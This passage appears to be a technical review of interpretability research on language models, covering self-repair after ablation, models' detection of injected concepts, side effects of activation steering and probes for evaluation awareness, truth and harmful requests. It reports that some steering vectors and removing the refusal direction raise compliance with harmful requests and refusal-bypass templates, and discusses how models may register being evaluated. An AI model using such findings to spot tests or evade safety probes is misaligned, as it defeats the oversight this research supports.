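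The preferred answer's logit fell much less than the removed layer's contribution would suggest. A later attention layer often contributed more than usual, and some late multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately, lowered the logit less than they normally do. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these two changes together recovered about 70% of the loss. No layers had been switched off during training, so the model hadn't learned to compensate from practice with missing layers.

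Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, repeated the test with single attention heads on ordinary text. They defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where DE is the head's direct effect, the amount it adds to the correct token's logit without going through later components. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

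Self-repair has been found in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes more than making up for the original loss. This shows that self-repair isn't confined to large models, but not that it is equally strong at every size.

Normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its length, may account for 30% of the repair. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the division leaves the remaining contributions larger. Steering would tend to have the opposite effect, because adding a large vector usually lengthens the stream, which makes the model's original logits smaller. Self-repair after removal is therefore only a partial guide to how a model responds to steering.

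*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) applies a similar idea to steering. It proposes that natural activations lie in separate regions, or basins, and that successive layers pull a disturbed activation back into one of them. Steering would then work when it moves the activation into a different basin. If this correction were stronger in larger models, they would need larger steering vectors, and counting spoken restarts would not detect the correction.

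### Reporting an injected concept

In other experiments, researchers ask the model directly whether something has altered its activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested Claude models with vectors for 50 random words. Each vector was the model's activation on the prompt "Tell me about {word}" minus the average activation for other words. Lindsey told the model that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes before the word had appeared in its answer and then named the right concept.

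Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. None of the released Claude models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Among the less capable models, though, success was not strongly related to general capability.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) ran the test on open models with 500 concepts. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier conversation of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, then asked it about them. By default the model almost always denied the injection, although the logit lens showed clear signs of detection that faded in the final layers. Adding a document arguing that AI introspection is possible made the model report far more injections.

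| Model | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | about 20%, with the right concept | 0% | Lindsey |
| Gemma 3 27B, base | 39.5–41.7% | 42.3% | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* |
| Gemma 3 27B, instruction-tuned | 10.8% | 0% | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* |
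| Qwen 32B, default prompt | 0.3% | not given | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues |
| Qwen 32B, with the document | 39.9% | 0.6 points above default | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues |

The detection rates aren't directly comparable. The figure to compare with Claude's 20% is the 4.6% of trials in which instruction-tuned Gemma named the right concept, and that was at half Gemma's most effective injection strength. False alarms matter just as much. The base version of Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one, so its high detection rate isn't evidence that it notices injections.

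The result also varies widely at a fixed size, as the three Gemma rows show. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* compared training stages of OLMo 3.1 32B. The detection rate was 11.5 points below the false-alarm rate after ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, and 9.8 points above it after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Qwen3 235B detected more injections than Gemma 3 27B and had no false alarms on the standard prompt, but the two models differ in training as well as size.

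Models can detect an injection without recognising its content. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), a Qwen model gave no false alarms in 30 control trials and a Llama model gave none in 50, but both often named the wrong concept after correctly reporting an injection.

### Tests that a bias towards "yes" can't distort

Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, found that a yes-or-no question fails to test whether Llama 3.1 8B detects an injected thought. Injecting a concept made the model more likely to answer "Yes" both when asked about an injected thought and when asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 and an average difference of practically zero. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reached the same conclusion about this model.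 Lindsey had run a similar check on Claude Opus 4.1 and found no general shift towards "yes", so a comparison that doesn't correct for this shift could make small models look better at detection than they are.

Hahami and colleagues instead asked the model which of several sentences contained the injection, or which of two contained the stronger one. A general bias towards answering "yes" can't help with either task.

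With the best layer and strength for each model, Llama 1B picked the right sentence at most 20% of the time, no better than guessing. Llama 3B was right about 65% of the time and Llama 8B about 88%. In the Gemma 4 family, accuracy on one version of the strength comparison rose from about 85% at 2 billion parameters to 90% at 4 billion and 95% at 26 billion, though the largest model uses only about 4 billion per token. Choosing the best layer favours deeper models, but each result averages thousands of trials, so luck can't explain the large gap in Llama. These results are the clearest evidence that larger models detect a disturbance more accurately, though the trend wasn't fully consistent across tests.

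Training can reverse the ranking by size, making the smallest model the most accurate. Hahami and colleagues fine-tuned the three Llama models to locate injections among ten sentences. Averaged over all layers and strengths, accuracy rose from 9.6% to 60.6% in the 1B model, from 14.4% to 34.7% in the 3B model and from 16.8% to 28.3% in the 8B model.

### Detection without resistance

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) tested whether models that detect steering also resist it. They fine-tuned seven models to report and name injected concepts, and asked five of them 150 factual questions while steering them towards a plausible wrong answer. The last two columns give the share of trials in which the model produced that answer, before and after the fine-tuning.

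| Model | Detection before | Detection after | Wrong answer before | Wrong answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | – | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | – | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |

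After training, no model reported an injection when there was none. The larger model detected more injections in both the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 pairs, but Gemma 2 9B did better than Llama 3 70B. The gap between the Llama models may not be reliable, because Llama 3 8B reached 88% in a separate test of injection depth, at nearly the same depth as in the main experiment. That would put it level with the 70B model.

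All five models became easier to steer after being trained to detect steering. Part of the reason is that strong steering had previously made their answers incoherent. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent, while the trained version stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The training also weakened other safeguards. Without any steering, the trained Qwen complied with 23% of harmful requests, up from 1% before training.

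Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that in Gemma 2 9B, later layers gradually rotate different injected vectors towards one shared direction, which the model uses to report the injection. They argue that reporting the injection doesn't cancel the vector. The model detected new kinds of vector only if they pointed in a similar direction to those used in training, so it had learned to recognise a particular type of intervention rather than disturbances in general.

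A model can also act on steering without reporting it. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), OLMo 2 32B had a tool that removed the steering. It used the tool on about 35% of turns when the steering was strongly negative, 4 to 5% when it was positive and 7% when the direction was random. In one turn, the model called the tool and also wrote that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences.

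## Side effects of steering on unrelated behaviour

A steering vector meant to make a model more honest might also make it worse at arithmetic or more willing to help with a harmful request. If such side effects grow with model size, the range of usable steering strengths could shrink even where the vector still changes the target behaviour effectively.

### Less damage, or less effect of any kind

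A large model can seem to resist damage from steering for two reasons. It might lose less capability for the same change in the target behaviour, which would make steering more useful. Or the same nominal strength might have a weaker effect on both the target behaviour and other capabilities, so the damage would appear once the user raised the strength enough to get the intended effect.

Suppose a steering strength of 2 changes the target behaviour by 10 points in a small model and lowers accuracy by 6 points, while a large model needs a strength of 6 for the same change and also loses 6 points. The large model is no more robust, although it would look more robust if both models were compared at a strength of 2.

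Hao and colleagues conclude that steering degrades larger models less. They steered Llama 3 8B and 70B on 540 synthetic questions resembling real user requests, and had the 70B model rate the coherence of the answers. Coherence fell much faster in the 8B model as steering strength increased. But the target behaviour also needed about three times the strength to peak in the 70B model, so the difference could easily arise because the same strength has less effect on the larger model overall. The 70B model might also have favoured text in its own style when rating the answers.

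Their capability test suggests the opposite. They steered both models at a strength of +2 and scored them on a small part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The table shows the percentage change from the unsteered score for vectors built from different numbers of examples.

| Examples | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −30.7 | −60.0 |
| 3 | −4.8 | −17.3 |
| 5 | +3.2 | −9.0 |
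| 21 | +2.1 | −13.8 |
| 55 | +3.2 | −7.4 |
| 89 | +3.7 | −8.4 |

The 70B model did worse in every row, even though a strength of 2 should have pushed it less. The results are hard to interpret because steering towards a personality trait is unlikely to improve a model's knowledge, so the 8B model's gains are probably noise or an effect of the answer format. A vector that biases a model towards one answer letter could also change its multiple-choice score without changing its knowledge. Still, these figures conflict with the paper's general claim that larger models resist degradation.

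Hao and colleagues also measured perplexity, which rises as a model assigns lower probability to a text, but they didn't do so for the 70B model. They collected Llama 3 8B's unsteered answers to two sets of questions and checked how likely the steered model was to give the same answers. At a strength of 1, perplexity rose on almost every topic in the first set, which came from existing tests of model behaviour. On the second set, free-form questions written by another model, they found no detectable improvement in perplexity. This measure treats any departure from the unsteered answer as damage, including the change the user wanted.

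In a test on ordinary text, steering Gemma 2 2B with a single SAE latent for French raised the likelihood of a French passage the most and lowered that of a Dutch passage the most. Some such damage is unavoidable, because a model that makes some texts more likely must make others less likely.

### What random directions would predict

There is a theoretical reason to expect steering to have smaller side effects in wider models. Language models probably represent more features than their residual stream has dimensions, which is called superposition. The features' directions then can't all be perpendicular, so steering along one also changes the activations along others.

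Let $u$ be the direction of the steering vector, $\alpha$ the length of the push, and $f$ the direction of an unrelated feature, with $u$ and $f$ both of length 1. The push changes the feature's reading by $\alpha\,(u\cdot f)$. In a stream of width $d$, the squared cosines between $u$ and any $d$ perpendicular axes add up to 1. If $u$ is random, no axis is special, so each squared cosine averages $1/d$. The typical cosine and the total squared effect over $N$ features are therefore

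$$|u\cdot f| \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha^2 (u\cdot f_i)^2 \approx \alpha^2\,\frac{N}{d}$$

The typical cosine between a steering vector and an unrelated feature's direction is 0.029 in Gemma 3 1B (width 1,152) and 0.014 in Gemma 3 27B (width 5,376). A steering vector of the same length therefore shifts each unrelated feature about half as far in the larger model. If the number of features grows in proportion to the width, here by a factor of 4.7, the sum of the squared shifts stays the same but is spread over more features. If the number grows faster than the width, the sum rises.

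Which quantity matters depends on how the later layers respond to small changes. If small changes barely affect them, side effects should be weaker in the wider model, but they may not be if many small changes add up. The estimate also keeps $\alpha$ fixed. If the residual stream's norm grows as $\sqrt{d}$ and the experimenter scales $\alpha$ to match, the push on each feature no longer shrinks with width.

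The weakest assumption is that the directions are random. Training can place related features close together, and a vector averaged from real text may include tone, length or formality along with the intended behaviour.

The rest of the model can also amplify a random vector by very different amounts, depending on the layer where it is added. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa added tiny random vectors to Gemma 2 2B while it answered arithmetic questions, and divided the change in the logits by the length of the vector. This ratio was 1,038 at layer 18, 415 at layer 24 and 1,469 at layer 25, the last layer. The largest is 3.5 times the smallest, while the width estimate predicts only a 2.2-fold difference between Gemma 3 1B and 27B. Differences in side effects between model sizes could therefore come from the choice of layer.

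### Side effects on 67 behaviours

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest measurements in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, though they test the width estimate only indirectly. They steered Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B towards behaviours such as conciseness, empathy and initiative, using difference-of-means vectors about 46% of the way through each model's layers. For each vector, they found the widest range of strengths that didn't ruin the text, then generated answers at five strengths within that range. Another language model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale of 1 to 4. They define a side effect as the change in an untargeted behaviour's score across the whole range of strengths.

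| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of behaviours with a significant side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Median size of a significant side effect | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Significant side effects above half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |
| Maximum strength, lowest to highest across behaviours | 0.008–0.06 | 0.02–0.1 | 0.3–0.8 |

Side effects were more common and larger in Gemma 3 12B than in the 4B model. The test was about equally sensitive in both, so sensitivity doesn't explain the difference. But the 12B model could be steered more strongly before its text broke down, and side effects were measured across each model's full usable range. If the normalised strengths are comparable, that range was roughly twice as wide in the 12B model, while the median significant side effect was only a quarter larger. Steering may therefore have caused smaller side effects per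 unit of strength in the 12B model, but larger ones at the limit of its usable range. Ong and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing effect sizes only within a model. Dividing each side effect by the vector's effect on its target behaviour would give a fairer comparison across sizes.

The study's random-vector control is more informative about the theory. Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the calibrated strength. The smallest side effect the study could reliably detect was about 0.10 points, or 14 times as large. Chance overlap between random directions is therefore unlikely to explain most of the side effects that matter, although the control had only six measurements and one random seed.

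The side effects also followed a pattern that random overlap wouldn't produce. A single trade-off between elaborate and terse answers accounted for about 64% of their variance in each model. For instance, vectors that made the model take more initiative also tended to make it give more examples and fewer short answers. Some behaviours were much easier to disturb than others. The behaviour being measured explained 34 to 49% of the variation in the size of the effects, compared with 5 to 15% for the vector that caused them.

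The angles between steering vectors predicted side effects poorly. The best measure based on cosine similarity explained at most 23% of the variation between pairs of behaviours. Side effects often depend on which behaviour in a pair is steered, and cosine similarity can't capture this because it is symmetric. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, whereas steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18 to 26% had opposite signs like this.

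Ong and colleagues had more success when they accounted for the layers in between. They fitted a linear map from the steered layer to a later one on unsteered text, applied it to each steering vector, and read the result with linear probes. For the side effects predicted to be largest, this method predicted the direction correctly 68 to 78% of the time, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common direction.

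### Effect per unit of damage

Billa's measure of steering efficiency comes closer to separating the two kinds of resistance, because it divides the intended effect by the unintended one:

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{\Delta P}{\text{KL}_{\text{collateral}}}$$

Here $\Delta P$ is the rise in the target token's probability, and the denominator is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that steering causes on 50 unrelated prompts. Because the metric is a ratio, a vector with little effect on the target doesn't score well merely because its side effects are also small.

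The table compares the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B with the layer Billa's linear accuracy measure recommends.

| Task | Recommended layer | Efficiency there | Efficiency at layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 24 | 1.31 | 0.00 |
| Arithmetic | 23 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| Word changes | 24 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Analogies | 24 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Geography | 25 | 0.28 | 0.00 |

For arithmetic, steering did more damage at the recommended layer, layer 23, than at layer 13. Dividing $\Delta P$ by the efficiency gives a divergence of about 0.29 at layer 23 and 0.06 at layer 13. But steering raised the target's probability by 0.239 at layer 23 and by only 0.006 at layer 13, so choosing a layer by damage alone would have favoured layer 13, where steering had almost no effect.

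Efficiency varied even more between concepts than between these layers. It was 3.3 for Europe/Asia and 13.8 for mammal/bird, whose vector was about half as long. Across 27 concepts in this model, a vector's length had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the damage it did. Vector length may also help explain the heavy losses in Hao and colleagues' few-example MMLU test, because a vector averaged over only one or two pairs is likely to be longer.

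Efficiency is a weak measure for comparing models of different sizes because it depends on steering strength. When steering is weak, $\Delta P$ grows roughly in proportion to the strength, while the divergence grows with the square of the strength, so doubling the strength halves the efficiency. Billa reports two arithmetic results that fit this pattern, one with twice the $\Delta P$ of the other and nearly five times the divergence. Comparing models at the same $\Delta P$ would avoid this problem. Billa gives efficiency figures for only three models, which come from different families and have at most 2.8 billion parameters, so the figures can't show a trend with size.

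### Side effects on safety

Average divergence on neutral prompts can miss changes in a small set of important answers. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) used 18 datasets to check for such changes in three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, steered to alter refusal, bias or hallucination. Side effects on social behaviours, such as flattering users or prolonging conversations, reached 76%. Steering against hallucination shifted political views by up to 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model. Each model comes from a different family, so these differences can't be attributed to size.

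In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered four sizes of Qwen2.5 with CAA vectors for nine behaviours, including sycophancy and openness, at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They measured how often each model complied with harmful requests, asked either plainly or with one of two simple prompt templates meant to get around refusals. The table gives the average change in compliance, in percentage points, ignoring its direction.

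| Model | Plain requests | First template | Second template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.65 | 1.43 | 3.34 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.87 | 13.45 | 8.21 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.33 | 20.64 | 15.56 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.21 | 12.74 | 17.85 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more susceptible. That is true of the second template, but the first template had its largest effect on the 14B model, and the 32B model changed the least on plain requests. The larger models also complied less often before steering. If the 3B model already complied with the templates much of the time, steering had less room to increase its compliance. All four models were also steered at the same raw strengths, so the effective strength may have differed between them.

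Li and colleagues didn't test random vectors of equal length. That control would be especially useful here because their measure treats rises and falls alike, so random changes in a few answers can't cancel out. Some of the 2 to 4 point change on plain requests might therefore appear with any vector of the same length. The largest individual changes, a rise of 57 points and a fall of 50, are much harder to explain this way.

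They attribute the side effects to overlap with the direction that controls refusal. With the first template, a vector's cosine similarity with that direction explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in every model except the 3B one. Removing the overlapping component reduced the average side effect by about 19 to 20% in the three larger Qwen models and 11% in the 3B model, so the overlap contributes, but most of the effect remained without it.

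*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) also finds that different steering vectors partly share a component. Averaging the harmful components of three vectors and removing that average from a fourth, for sycophancy, cut the rise in attack success from 10.6 to 4.7 points. This is more evidence against purely random overlap. But in Gemma 3 4B, Ong and colleagues found almost no relationship between a vector's cosine with the refusal direction and its effect on refusal. They scored borderline requests instead of deliberate attempts to get around refusals, which could explain the disagreement. Either way, a low cosine doesn't show that a vector is safe.

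Standard capability tests are also poor at detecting these changes. In the study by Li and colleagues, steering changed MMLU accuracy by at most 0.5 points at 3B, 12.3 at 7B, 3.2 at 14B and 1.5 at 32B. The 12.3-point change was an improvement, and the unsteered 7B model had scored 20 points below the 3B model, so the change probably reflects answer formatting. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, each of the four Qwen models scored exactly the same with and without each vector. These identical scores are surprising because the vectors change refusals so much, and they raise doubts about whether steering was active during the test.

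*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer case of a safety change that capability scores did not reveal. Preventative steering adds a vector for an unwanted trait while fine-tuning on data that shows the trait, then removes the vector for testing. The aim is to reduce the pressure during training to build the trait into the weights. As steering strength increased, MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points. But with a hallucination vector, attack success on HarmBench, which tests harmful compliance, fell from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 91.2% to 6.3% in the 14B model.

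Attack success fell 17 points more in the larger model, but it started higher there, and steering removed about 93 or 94% of the successful attacks in both models. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data had probably caused much of the models' compliance with these attacks, so the vector may mostly have prevented damage from the training. The sycophancy vector had smaller effects, which varied by benchmark. In the 14B model, attack success on HarmBench stayed at 48%, while compliance with unsafe requests on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single training run, and Tang and colleagues didn't try random vectors, so small differences between the two sizes mean little.

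Even in a large model, side effects can depend heavily on the steering method. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) steered Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty with several methods. One of them, StTP, lowered the MMLU score by 16 points at its working strength, because it corrects tokens on the dishonest side of a boundary and many neutral tokens fell on that side. Another, StMP, kept the score within about 3 points of the unsteered score over the full range of strengths.

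## Whether probes read larger models more accurately

A probe only reads activations, so it can't make a model incoherent or change its answers to unrelated questions, but its readings can be inaccurate. Larger models store more knowledge and have wider residual streams, which gives a linear classifier more information to use. In one large study, probe accuracy rises steadily with model size on six safety-related tasks. For evaluation awareness, however, two studies used nearly the same probe and reached opposite conclusions.

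### Two studies of evaluation awareness

Both studies took their method from *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), which tested only Llama 3.3 70B. The method starts from 203 synthetic questions, such as whether the model is aware that it is being evaluated. Each question comes with one answer that fits a test and one that fits ordinary use. At every layer, the probe direction is the difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of answer, as in CAA, but scaled to a length of 1.

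The test data are 400 prompts from a separate source, the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which labels each prompt as evaluation or deployment (ordinary use). For each prompt, the researchers project the activation at every token onto the probe direction and average the results. They then compute the AUROC over all prompts and report the score for each model's best layer.

In September 2025, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues reported in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that evaluation awareness follows a power law across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. Their evidence is a smoothed trend line through a scatter plot, and the text gives no exponent. In June 2026, Archit Manek tested 11 models in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* and found no such law. The last column below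 gives the models' accuracy when Manek asked them to classify the same prompts themselves.

| Model | Best AUROC | Relative depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 58.8% |
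| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 51.5% |

With 200 prompts of each kind, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.024, so many of the differences within Qwen 2.5 are too small to interpret. The drop from 3B to 7B is about three standard errors of the difference, and the drop across Gemma 2 is more than four. These figures are good evidence that AUROC doesn't rise steadily with model size in either family, but they don't show that probes get worse as Qwen models grow.

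### Why the two studies disagree

Qwen 2.5 is the only family that both studies tested, and neither found a steady rise in probe accuracy across its sizes. Chaudhary and colleagues moved their Qwen results to an appendix because the best layers looked anomalous and earlier work suggested that Qwen models had seen some benchmarks during training. Leaving Qwen out removed the main counterexample to the power law. According to Manek, the earlier work concerned mathematics benchmarks, so he checked the SAD prompts directly. When he gave each model the first 60% of a prompt, its continuation barely overlapped with the real one, and Qwen did no better than the other families. Every model also predicted these prompts less well than similar ones from the same dataset. Qwen could still have been trained on general discussion of AI testing, but there is no sign that it had memorised the prompts.

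Excluding Qwen also shrank the sample, probably from 15 models to ten. Chaudhary and colleagues name only ten models from other families: five sizes of Gemma 3, two each of Phi-3 and Llama 3.1, and one GPT-OSS model. Two sizes can show only a rise or a fall, and a single size can't show a trend. The claim that the law holds within families therefore depends mostly on Gemma 3, whose 27B model was an outlier, with its best probe at layer 3.

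Gemma 3 may also be an unusual family. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applied the same probing method to more models, using a subset of the SAD prompts. The table gives the best AUROC at each model size, from smallest to largest.

| Family | Sizes | Instruction-tuned | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1B, 4B, 12B | 0.680, 0.755, 0.810 | 0.761, 0.773, 0.696 |
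| Gemma 2 | 2B, 9B | 0.687, 0.707 | 0.675, 0.755 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B, 3B | 0.860, 0.696 | 0.770, 0.757 |
| Qwen2 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B | 0.707, 0.659, 0.675 | 0.753, 0.686, 0.752 |
| Qwen3, reasoning off | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B | 0.718, 0.750, 0.748, 0.727, 0.684 | – |

Among the families with at least three sizes, probe accuracy rises steadily with size only in the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models, which make up five of the ten models in the power-law study. It doesn't rise with size in the base versions of the same models. A researcher who mostly tested instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models could easily find a trend that doesn't hold for other models.

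The results of Nayan and colleagues also weaken one of Manek's findings. Their figures for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 models are within 0.02 of his, but they don't find that Gemma 2 gets worse between 2B and 9B, as he did. The decline he found may depend on the particular prompts or on some detail of the set-up. One such detail is the chat template, the formatting that marks where each speaker's text begins. When Chaudhary and colleagues ran GPT-OSS 20B with three templates, the default produced a much higher peak than the other two.

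### Probes that rank prompts backwards

The two studies also score their probes differently. Manek reports the highest AUROC across layers, while Chaudhary and colleagues report the greatest distance from 0.5 in either direction. Under the second method, an AUROC of 0.2 counts the same as one of 0.8, even though it means the probe usually ranks prompts the wrong way round. The example below uses two invented models with two layers each.

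| | AUROC at layer A | AUROC at layer B | Highest AUROC | Greatest distance from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Larger model | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The smaller model has the higher AUROC, but the larger model looks twice as evaluation-aware when measured by the AUROC's distance from chance. At the larger model's layer B, the probe ranks a deployment prompt above an evaluation prompt 80% of the time, so anyone using it to flag evaluations would mostly flag deployment prompts.

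Reversed layers seem to be common with this method. In instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B, Nayan and colleagues found a best AUROC of 0.755 but an average of 0.465 over all layers, so many layers must have been below 0.5. A score based on distance can therefore easily select a reversed layer, and it can also create an upward trend if reversals become stronger with size. The published power-law results don't show which layers were reversed, so readers can't tell how much of the trend comes from reversals.

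A probe score's distance from 0.5 is a reasonable measure of whether the activations contain any usable difference, because a reversed probe would work if the researcher flipped its sign. The researcher would need to use separate labelled data to decide whether to flip it.

Manek's scores also have a sign problem. His probe direction points from deployment towards evaluation, but he treats deployment as the positive class when computing the AUROC. Taken literally, a score above 0.5 means that deployment prompts lie further in the "evaluation" direction, and a layer where the probe worked as intended would score below 0.5. He warns that the scores measure only separability and that their sign has no natural meaning. But he then picks the layer with the highest AUROC, which excludes any layer that separates the prompts very well in the other direction. Recomputing both studies' scores with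 the sign chosen on separate data would show how much of the disagreement comes from scoring.

### Why the best layer might move

Manek's main finding is that the best layer moves from late to early as models grow. In Qwen 2.5, it is near the end of the network at 1.5B and 3B, at relative depths of 0.96 and 0.97, and within the first few layers at 14B and 32B, at 0.02 and 0.03. The 0.5B model doesn't fit the pattern because its best layer is a third of the way through. Gemma 2 shows a similar but smaller shift, from 0.89 and 0.98 at the two smaller sizes to 0.30 at the largest. In Llama 3.2, the best layer is near the middle at both sizes.

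Manek suggests that small models may detect evaluations from local cues that take many layers to become linearly separable, while large models represent the overall context early. He is cautious about this explanation because a probe can't distinguish a feature the model computes late from one that is present earlier in a form the probe can't read.

The first few layers are unlikely to contain an abstract representation of context, though. Before layer 1, the residual stream contains only token embeddings, the fixed vectors that the model looks up for each token. Attention has not yet moved information between tokens, so a probe there can respond to which words a prompt contains, but not to how they fit together.

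The mismatch in token positions makes this worse. Manek builds the probe from the activation at the answer token, such as "A" or "B", but scores prompts by averaging over all their tokens. Qwen 2.5 14B has 48 layers, so a relative depth of 0.021 corresponds to layer 1, and he reads the stream before each layer's computation. There, the activation at the answer token is just the embedding of the letter, whatever the question was. If a share $p$ of the evaluation answers are A, the rest are B, and each deployment answer is the other letter, the difference of means is

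$$\Delta\mu = (2p-1)\,(e_A - e_B)$$

where $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the embeddings of the two letters. Scaling it to a length of 1 removes everything about the evaluation questions except the sign, which depends on whether A or B is the more common evaluation answer. The probe would then rank prompts by whether their words are more similar to the letter A or the letter B. An AUROC of 0.754 from such a probe would show that the two groups of prompts use different vocabulary, and nothing about whether the model can tell a test from ordinary use.

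This calculation assumes that the layers are numbered from 1, as the paper describes. If the code numbers them from 0, one layer has already run, and some of the question could have reached the answer token. Either way, a baseline that uses only the words of each prompt would help check the early peaks.

Another kind of probe can respond mainly to surface cues such as format. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. The probes labelled 94.5% of ordinary requests as evaluations after she rewrote them in a benchmark format. She tested only one model, so her results don't show whether surface cues are stronger in larger models.

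The best layer is also an unstable measure when several layers score almost equally well. Nayan and colleagues found that turning on Qwen3 14B's reasoning mode moved the best layer from 33 to 6, although the best AUROC changed only from 0.684 to 0.696. They also found the best layer of instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B at layer 4, whereas Manek found it almost at the end. A slight drop in the late layers' scores could therefore make the best layer earlier in larger models, even if the early layers score no higher.

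After controlling for surface cues, Acharya and colleagues found that larger models can be easier to probe for the letters in a word at one token but no easier at another. They probed 16 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, both at the word itself in a sentence that wasn't a question and at the last token of a question about the word. Accuracy grew reliably with size only at the end of the question, and there only in the later half of the network. In the first quarter, probes for the last letter averaged 75% accuracy and showed no trend with size. Probes on Qwen3 0.6B beat the surface-cue baseline by 26 points at the end of the question and 31 at the word, while probes on Phi-4 14B beat it by 43 and 34.

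### Probes for truth, harm and deception

The best evidence that probes improve with model size comes from *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, in which Yuchen Wu and Jerry Wei tested 20 base models from five families. They built six datasets of up to a million examples, covering truth, sycophancy, policy violations, harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads). The examples come in pairs that differ only in the part that decides the label, so a probe can't rely on the length or layout of the text. One pair in the truth dataset consists of the statements that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army and that he served in the Marine Corps.

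Their main probe reads every layer at every token. On the truth task, its error, defined as 1 minus the AUROC, fell from 0.18 in Qwen 2.5 0.5B to 0.056 in the 72B model. With $N$ the size in billions of parameters, the error with a million labels follows

$$E(N) = 0.15\,N^{-0.22}$$

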